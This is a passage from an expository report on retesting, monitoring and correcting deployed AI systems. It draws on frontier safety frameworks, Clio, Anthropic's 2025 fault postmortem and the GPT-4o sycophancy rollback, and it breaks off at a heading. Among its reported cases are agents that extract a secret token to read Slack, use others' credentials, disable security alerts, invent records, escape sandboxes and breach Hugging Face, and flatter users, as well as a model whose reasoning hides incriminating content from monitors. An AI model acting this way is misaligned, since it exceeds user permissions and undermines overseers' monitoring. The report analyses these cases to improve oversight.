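Anthropic has since replaced that rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps these reports, with provisions for their timing and for external review. Someone has to look at the evidence again for each report, but a deadline alone doesn't guarantee new tests.

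OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (15 April 2025), bases the decision to test again mainly on changes to a model or its deployment. It applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and changes to an existing model such as enabling fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding significant features. OpenAI also treats any one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, and says it will reassess its evaluations as methods for drawing out capability improve.

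OpenAI's framework covers small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is a little circular, because OpenAI may need to test an update to discover such an increase. In unclear cases, its own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and from there to external release.

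OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a separate policy that covers the company's legal duties. One of those duties comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. OpenAI says it will reassess a model and update its report as appropriate if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

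For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is needed. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception is risky if the old model stays in use after the new one arrives. Planned releases can also be delayed, as happened when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. The company says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests after an update or a suspected change in risk, but this does not commit it to running them.

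These policies also cover only extreme harm. The Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer policy includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Dangerous advice about fan heaters is unlikely to meet either standard, so the retailer needs its own triggers.

### How firm the written rules are

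*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on how much they commit the companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 54%.

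Most developers scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and included no process for detecting new threats. This is a serious gap in a review policy, because a trigger tied to known dangers may not prompt a new test when users discover a different one. The median score for risk treatment, which includes choosing safeguards and monitoring whether they work, was 21%. Stelling and colleagues also argue that developers need to check safeguards again when outsiders find better attacks or better ways of using a model, even if the model hasn't changed.

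The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers also had to use judgement in scoring vague language. The study predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so its scores do not describe the current rules. But its criticism of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applies just as well to OpenAI's optional lighter tests.

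A developer can also change its triggers for retesting. Anthropic put versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy into effect between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 in July. Frequent revision may be sensible in a new field, but outsiders need to know what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers disclose these changes.

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements that accompanied them. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about the change.

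For 64% of material changes (95% confidence interval 59–69%), the developer's account did not identify the change and its direction. This includes cases where the developer mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without explaining how it had changed. For 30% of material changes, the developer mentioned neither. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The account did not identify the change and its direction for 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

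The exact percentages call for caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 rows. No second person coded the rows independently. Under the coding rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened, which raises the share of weakenings. On the other hand, Zhu's checks moved 46 changes from silent to partly announced, which lowered the 30% figure.

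Developers can show what they changed fairly easily. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy, or redline, with most of its revisions. Zhu traced the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the redline. Readers who had only the written summaries would have missed two of them under the stricter definition. California requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, but Zhu argues that they should also have to list each change. Without that list, a regulator might not notice that a trigger no longer requires a retest.

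### Making a retest resemble use

After a trigger fires, the developer has to choose what to test. OpenAI's method of replaying real chats, described in the previous section, needs some changes to work for agents, because agents also change files and use outside services. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use in Codex, the company's coding agent, on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff.

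Each task had involved at least one tool, and OpenAI had to be able to recover the conversation and the state of the files. It kept the conversation fixed up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each regenerate that turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitoring model then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

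Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (0.135%). With so few flags, the size of the reduction is very uncertain. If the flags are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 70%. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, although flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages, without clear permission.

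Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have recognised such behaviour.

To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't state might.

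I would put more weight on another problem.

The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because misbehaviour has become harder to detect. The simulation also replays only one turn, so it can't reveal problems that build up over a long job. OpenAI's engineers also use Codex differently from its customers, so the company treats the result mainly as evidence about internal deployment.

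The method is still well suited to retesting. Both models were given the same tasks, so a change in what people asked for can't explain the difference between them. The retailer could similarly replay last month's conversations with the browser switched on and compare the answers.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical device regulation lets manufacturers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settle some of these questions before an update exists. A significant change to a marketed device can require a new submission to the FDA, which slows updates to software that its maker retrains often. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess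 their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

The maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the retrained version misses no more strokes than the current one on a fixed set of test scans. That approval would not cover changing the software to detect tumours as well.

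The main advantage is that the company and the regulator agree on what counts as a routine change before anyone has a release date to meet. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the company's own advisory group makes that decision. But a plan agreed with the regulator depends on the device having a defined purpose and an accepted measure of performance. A general-purpose model has neither, and no plan can list every use that customers will find for it. Such a plan would suit the retailer's assistant better, because the assistant has a much narrower job than the model underneath it.

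### A trigger table for the retailer

Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a week and passed 3,000 representative tests without a dangerous answer. The upper limit on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so it could give up to 20 dangerous answers a week. The retailer now plans to add web access and expects ten times as many users. At 200,000 conversations a week, the same limit would mean up to 200. The table gives one possible set of triggers for retesting, with invented limits.

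| Trigger | What the old tests leave out | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Hidden instructions and bad advice on web pages | Replays recent conversations with the browser on, and runs repeated prompt injection attacks before launch |
| New instructions on when to browse | The effect of the new wording on all answers | Repeats the safety tests with the exact text it will deploy |
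| Each doubling of weekly use | The larger number of failures at the same rate | Doubles the number of clean tests, reaching 30,000 by the time use has grown tenfold |
| A new language or age group above 1% of users | Questions and risks specific to that group | Runs a separate set of tests for the group and reports its results separately |
| New model weights or customer fine-tuning | Potentially any behaviour | Repeats all release tests and regression tests |
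| A higher reasoning setting | Capabilities and behaviour at that setting | Repeats the capability and safety tests at the new setting |
| A new jailbreak or prompting method | What the method can draw out of the unchanged system | Tries it within a week, and restricts the affected function if it works |
| An incident | The failure and others like it | Tests close variants of the conversation before restoring the function |
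| Six months without a full retest | Gradual changes that set off no other trigger | Tests a fresh sample based on recent conversations |

The retailer would do better to add the browser before it adds the extra users. If it runs 30,000 clean tests to prepare for the extra users and then adds the browser, it will have to repeat many of them, because they were run on an assistant that could not read the web. It could instead add the browser for a small group of existing customers, fix what goes wrong, and run the larger set of tests on that version before opening it to everyone else.

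## Detecting problems in systems in use

With web access and ten times as many users, the retailer's assistant now handles 200,000 conversations a week. If one person can read 200 a day, reading them all would take 200 people working five days a week. The retailer has to rely on partial evidence from random samples, automated classifiers, aggregate usage analysis, complaints, service measurements and reports from outsiders. These sources catch different problems, and some require staff to read far more of customers' private conversations than others.

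### Random samples

Suppose the retailer picks 200 conversations at random each week and finds wrong advice about returns in six of them. It can estimate that 3% of conversations contain such advice, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. Complaints and classifiers can't provide that estimate on their own, because they pick out unusual conversations. A person reading the sample may also notice a problem that nobody thought to look for, if it is fairly common.

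A week's sample will probably miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has an 18% chance of appearing in it, and one that occurs once in a million has a 0.02% chance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It adds that changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models, and that when safeguards block an action, they also hide what the model would have done without them.

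OpenAI uses AI agents to search for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The agents alter tasks and environments to provoke bad behaviour, and have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

Ordinary traffic is still worth reading because models may behave differently there than in tests, and not always worse. In one OpenAI study, models that tended to question their tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

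Random sampling is intrusive relative to the number of problems it finds, since nearly everyone whose conversation reviewers read has done nothing wrong. Deleting names helps, but a customer who mentions a rare illness and a small village may still be easy to identify.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a program that scores conversations for signs of a particular problem, such as a request for help with fraud. It can score every conversation, so staff need to read only the ones it flags. But someone has to define the problem first, and when serious harm is rare, most of the flagged conversations will be harmless.

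Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 harmful conversations but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. A reviewer who checks 200 alerts a day would need about 50 days to get through them all, and would find a real case about once every five days.

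The problem is that harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, not that the classifier is bad. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the same classifier would produce about 19,900 alerts, half of them real.

A second screening stage can remove most of the false alarms before anyone reads them. If a larger, slower model re-examines the 10,010 alerts, keeps 95% of the harmful conversations and lets through 2% of the harmless ones, the reviewers have about 210 alerts left to read, or one day's work. Because the second model handles only 0.1% of the traffic, it could cost 1,000 times as much per conversation as the first and only double the total computing bill.

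| Method | Harmful conversations found, on average | Conversations people read | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 |
| One classifier | 9.9 | About 10,010 | 50 |
| Classifier, then a second stage | 9.4 | About 210 | 1 |

The second stage can't recover harmful conversations that the first one missed, so the share caught falls from 99% to 94%. The time saved also depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both models wrongly flag questions from electricians, and the second lets through half the false alarms instead of 2%, the reviewers still have 25 days of work.

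Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, propose a similar division of labour for medical uses of AI. Automated graders do the high-volume grading, while clinical experts examine selected cases and set the standard for checking the graders. The researchers, most of them at Google, prefer a grader from a different family of models than the system it grades, which should make shared blind spots less likely.

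The 99% in the example would also be hard to establish. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test its classifier on about 300 harmful conversations, and the classifier would have to catch them all, to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If one conversation in a million is harmful, the developer would have to find every harmful conversation among 300 million without relying on the classifier. It will probably have to write its own test cases instead, and the classifier may do worse on real conversations.

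Software processes every conversation, and with one classifier, staff read about 1,000 harmless flagged conversations for each harmful one. The second stage cuts that to about 21, which reduces both the intrusion on users' privacy and the work for staff.

### Clio and the analysis of usage in bulk

Classifiers are little use against a form of misuse that nobody has described yet. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, presented a tool that Anthropic had built to find such patterns. Clio uses Claude models to sort conversations into groups and describe each group, so that analysts can learn what people are doing without reading what they wrote. It works in four steps:

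1. **Summarise.** A model goes through each conversation and notes features such as its topic or the task the user set, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. **Cluster.** The software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. **Remove identifying detail.** The software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details, and a further check deletes any group whose description still contains some. Anything that could identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people counts as private.
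4. **Inspect.** Analysts browse the groups on a map or in a hierarchy, and can colour them by language, growth or the share of requests that the model refused.

For the retailer, this might reveal a group of conversations about stopping heaters from switching off automatically, even if nobody had thought to build a classifier for that subject.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would cost only about $4,900 at the same rate.

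Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find abuse that they could not have detected from any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. The company also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it knew its earlier tests could not have covered every risk.

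Clio also helped check Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average rating in each group with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers had flagged only 60% of conversations in a group requesting uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that the ratings and the classifiers shared.

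Clio is poorly suited to finding a single dangerous user because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It can't prove that a behaviour is absent or show what people did after the conversation ended. Tamkin and colleagues regarded its output as a source of leads, and Anthropic did not ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

Its privacy protections also depend on who is using it and why. For safety investigations, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. These exceptions are hard to avoid if the aim is to stop particular people from abusing the service, but they mean the stronger privacy claims apply only to research on general patterns of use.

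### Clio's successor and outside researchers

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used it to design and run their own studies. The groups were the SALT Lab at Stanford University, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, without access to the conversations themselves.

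The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding can help reviewers see where an error would do the most harm, but it relies on a model's classification of the conversations.

Claude makes those classifications by answering a researcher's question, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, for every conversation. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to spot when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but some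 questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic.

The privacy protections remain in dispute. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and described protections it was exploring. An Imperial College London audit of the pilot did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue it did not adequately rule out their attack.

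### Complaints from users

Customers know things that no analysis of conversations can reveal, such as whether the refund arrived or the heater overheated. They can also report faults that nobody at the retailer has imagined. But they have to notice a fault before they can report it, and many who notice will go elsewhere without complaining. If the assistant gives 20 dangerous answers a week and one affected customer in 50 complains, the retailer will receive a complaint about once every two and a half weeks.

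Some faults are pleasant for the people they affect, as when a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough alone to monitor AI in health care. They note that people change how they phrase their questions as they get used to a model, so complaints from its first month may be a poor guide to its sixth. The workshop participants in the NIST report by Rao and colleagues left open how to avoid placing too much of the burden of monitoring on users.

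Complaints intrude little on users' privacy when users choose to hand over the conversation. They can still intrude on the privacy of other people mentioned in it who have not agreed to share their information, such as a neighbour whose address the user typed in.

### Measurements of the service

The retailer can continuously record response times, error rates, failed order lookups and the version of the model that handled each request. This doesn't require keeping what customers wrote, so they lose little privacy. These measurements quickly reveal an outage or a broken tool. They are much less useful for detecting bad answers, because a wrong answer doesn't necessarily take longer to deliver.

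The measurements can also be difficult to combine. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles to monitoring. A question to the retailer's assistant passes through the website, a filter, the rented model and the order database. These may run on several companies' computers, and to trace one bad answer, somebody has to match the records from all of them.

### How three faults went undetected in Claude

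Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse at overlapping times in August and September 2025. Anthropic could not quickly diagnose the problem from complaints, tests or service measurements. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

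The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could handle up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. Some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake and received worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to those servers by mistake, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

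These percentages understate the effect on individual users. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

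The second fault, a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips, began on 25 August. It occasionally caused Claude to produce Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or to make obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Anthropic introduced the third fault while trying to fix an older one. In December 2024, it had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, it removed the workaround and deployed what it believed was a proper fix. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. That fault now sometimes produced completely wrong results when the software looked for the most probable tokens. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5, and suspected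 that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Before deploying changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the changes on small groups of users. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task after an error that would annoy a user. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a small decline is hard to distinguish from chance. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

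Rarity alone does not explain the delay. With 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 misrouted, a random sample of 1,000 would have included about eight of them. But a person reading the answers might not have realised that a fault was to blame, since Claude also makes mistakes when its servers are working properly.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can see users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Looser rules might have shortened the investigation, but they would have exposed many users' conversations, including some that the errors had not affected.

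Anthropic reversed the second fault on 2 September and deployed a fix for the first on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. It reversed the third fault for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing more user reports. It could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had deployed measures against every known cause, and closed the incident on 17 September.

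The company said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. This might have caught the misrouting. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. But it asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because their examples had helped it separate the three faults.

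### Reports from outside

Outsiders other than customers also find problems. Researchers, journalists and other companies may test a system in ways its developer did not, and they can publish what they find. As with formal evaluations, their findings depend on what the developer lets them see.

How much closer access helps reviewers depends on what it lets them see. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff from four outside organisations will assess safety work inside OpenAI, but a critic of the programme said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

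Giving outsiders more access can also reduce users' privacy. In the Anthropic pilot, the outside groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company, but they received only aggregated results. Anthropic withheld or altered categories that described how people had bypassed its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. Anthropic described the process as slow and resource-intensive, so outside studies of this kind are unlikely to give early warning of a fault.

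### How much OpenAI says it monitors

OpenAI now monitors many of its systems for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving a user or acting without permission. This is separate from monitoring for malicious users. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The user's request was not malicious, so a classifier for malicious requests would not be expected to flag it.

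OpenAI's monitoring is most complete inside the company. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, published on 30 October, says OpenAI monitors all internal use of Codex, as well as every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. IT Brief UK's account of OpenAI's internal coding agents puts the unmonitored share of traffic at less than 0.1%, mainly from custom or local set-ups. That share is small, but 0.1% of 10 million tasks would still be 10,000. The same account says human reviewers see only interactions that look problematic.

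OpenAI is less exact about how much of its customers' use it monitors. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI said it had added this monitoring to all external use of the model that involved tools, and that doing so took significant computing power. The Tribune's report in October referred to "selected external deployments". By 18 November, OpenAI claimed to cover "most internal and external deployment settings" for its frontier models, and every internal setting where a model has tools. The share of conversations monitored is still unclear, because one setting may carry far more traffic than another.

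Nor does coverage measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches, and OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

Gaps in monitoring can still have serious consequences. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face in July began during internal evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that OpenAI produced this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published.

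A real escape in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. OpenAI said its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Anthropic had taken weeks to identify its faults the year before, but this comparison makes OpenAI's monitoring look somewhat better than it is. An escape breaks a clear rule, so it is easier to detect than slightly worse answers that look much like ordinary ones.

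## Containing and correcting a failure

After an alert, someone has to establish whether the failure is real, stop it from doing more harm, repair the system and decide when people can use it again. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides this work into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The stages come from NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. The paper focuses on catastrophes, but the procedure also works for less serious failures. It requires the developer to control access to the model, so it is little help with weights that anyone can download.

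### A bad answer on a Saturday night

Suppose a customer phones the retailer at 9 p.m. on a Saturday because the assistant has told her how to bypass the thermal cut-out on her heater. The employee who takes the call needs a way to switch off product advice, and permission to do so without contacting a director first. Preparation includes arranging both and deciding what customers will use while a function is off. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service, and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, because the written plan allows it. In December 2024, however, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after deployment, according to Neilon (2024) in *From Crisis to Control*.

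The employee first confirms the failure. He finds the conversation in the logs and reads the advice. He then asks the assistant the same question 100 times, with the same model version, instructions and tools, and gets the dangerous answer four times. If he had never got it, he would still know from the log that the failure had happened once, and by the rule of three, the failure rate for that question could still be as high as 3%.

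He then judges how severe it is, which depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people it could reach and whether it is still happening. A search of the week's conversations turns up 11 more customers who got the same advice. A bypassed cut-out can start a fire tonight, whereas a wrong returns deadline could probably wait until Monday, even if 5,000 people had been given it.

Containment starts before anyone knows the cause. The employee switches off advice about heaters and puts up a fixed message telling customers to unplug a heater that keeps cutting out. He also has to contact the 12 customers, because changing the assistant doesn't correct the advice they already have. O'Brien and colleagues give a much more serious example, in which someone uses a model to design a pathogen. Disabling the account may be enough if the developer acts early. Once the design is circulating, the developer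 has failed to contain that incident, but tighter limits on access may still prevent another.

Staff save a copy of the system as it was, then compare the bad conversations with good ones to find the cause. In all 12 bad conversations, the assistant had opened the same page on a repair forum. Blocking that page would be quick, but the assistant would still rely on other forums. The retailer therefore limits the assistant to manufacturers' manuals for repair questions.

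The retailer then retests the assistant and restores heater advice to a few customers first. For a model that could demonstrably cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeployment, with outside testers if possible. If no fix is good enough, the model stays off. They also warn that contracts promising minimum uptime can push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early, and suggest writing exceptions into those contracts.

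Finally, the retailer records what happened, what caused it and why the earlier tests missed it. It also adds the failed conversation to the set it tests after every later change.

### Choosing a correction

O'Brien and colleagues list corrections that range from blocking one account to physically destroying the hardware or data behind a model. A developer should often combine them, because the quick ones tend to be crude. The times below are rough estimates for a developer that runs the model itself and has prepared the controls.

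| Correction | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses them | Can alter unrelated answers, and the model may not always follow them |
| Filter | Hours for a simple rule, days or weeks for a trained classifier | Requests or answers that match | Blocks harmless requests and misses some rewordings |
| Account limits | Minutes | Chosen users, or everyone's rate of use | Banned users may open new accounts, and honest heavy users lose service |
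| Restricted function | Minutes, if a switch exists | One tool or subject | Customers lose something useful, and the harm may find another route |
| Rollback | Hours to about a day | Everyone on the new version | Loses the update's improvements and brings back old faults |
| Retraining | Days to months | Potentially every answer | Can change unrelated behaviour, so it needs a full retest |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the system | Breaks products that depend on it |

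Rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. In the hijacking scenario, the developer refuses to restore older models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

Retraining a model on people's ratings of its answers can steer it away from dangerous ones, but O'Brien and colleagues note that this doesn't remove the underlying capability. A new jailbreak may bring it out again.

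An AI system gets harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A hospital or power company that has built a model into its work needs a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

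When an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then rolled back the update. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025.

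The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

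Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of the behaviour tests. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group who got the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

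Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and the test measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both. The testers were judging something different, which is a good reason to take even a vague objection from them seriously.

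OpenAI's accounts give days and a few approximate times:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff watch early use and feedback, and by Sunday it is clear that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets with each conversation |
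| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Late on Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) gives the time of that first account. OpenAI issued the new instructions about two days after the full release, and the last users got the old model back roughly five days after the first users lost it. OpenAI said the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Changing the instructions first was sensible because it reduced the harm overnight without moving hundreds of millions of people to another model.

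OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results look good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Neither account reports measurements of how sycophantic the model was before, during or after the episode.

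### Why Claude Fable 5 was out of service for 18 days

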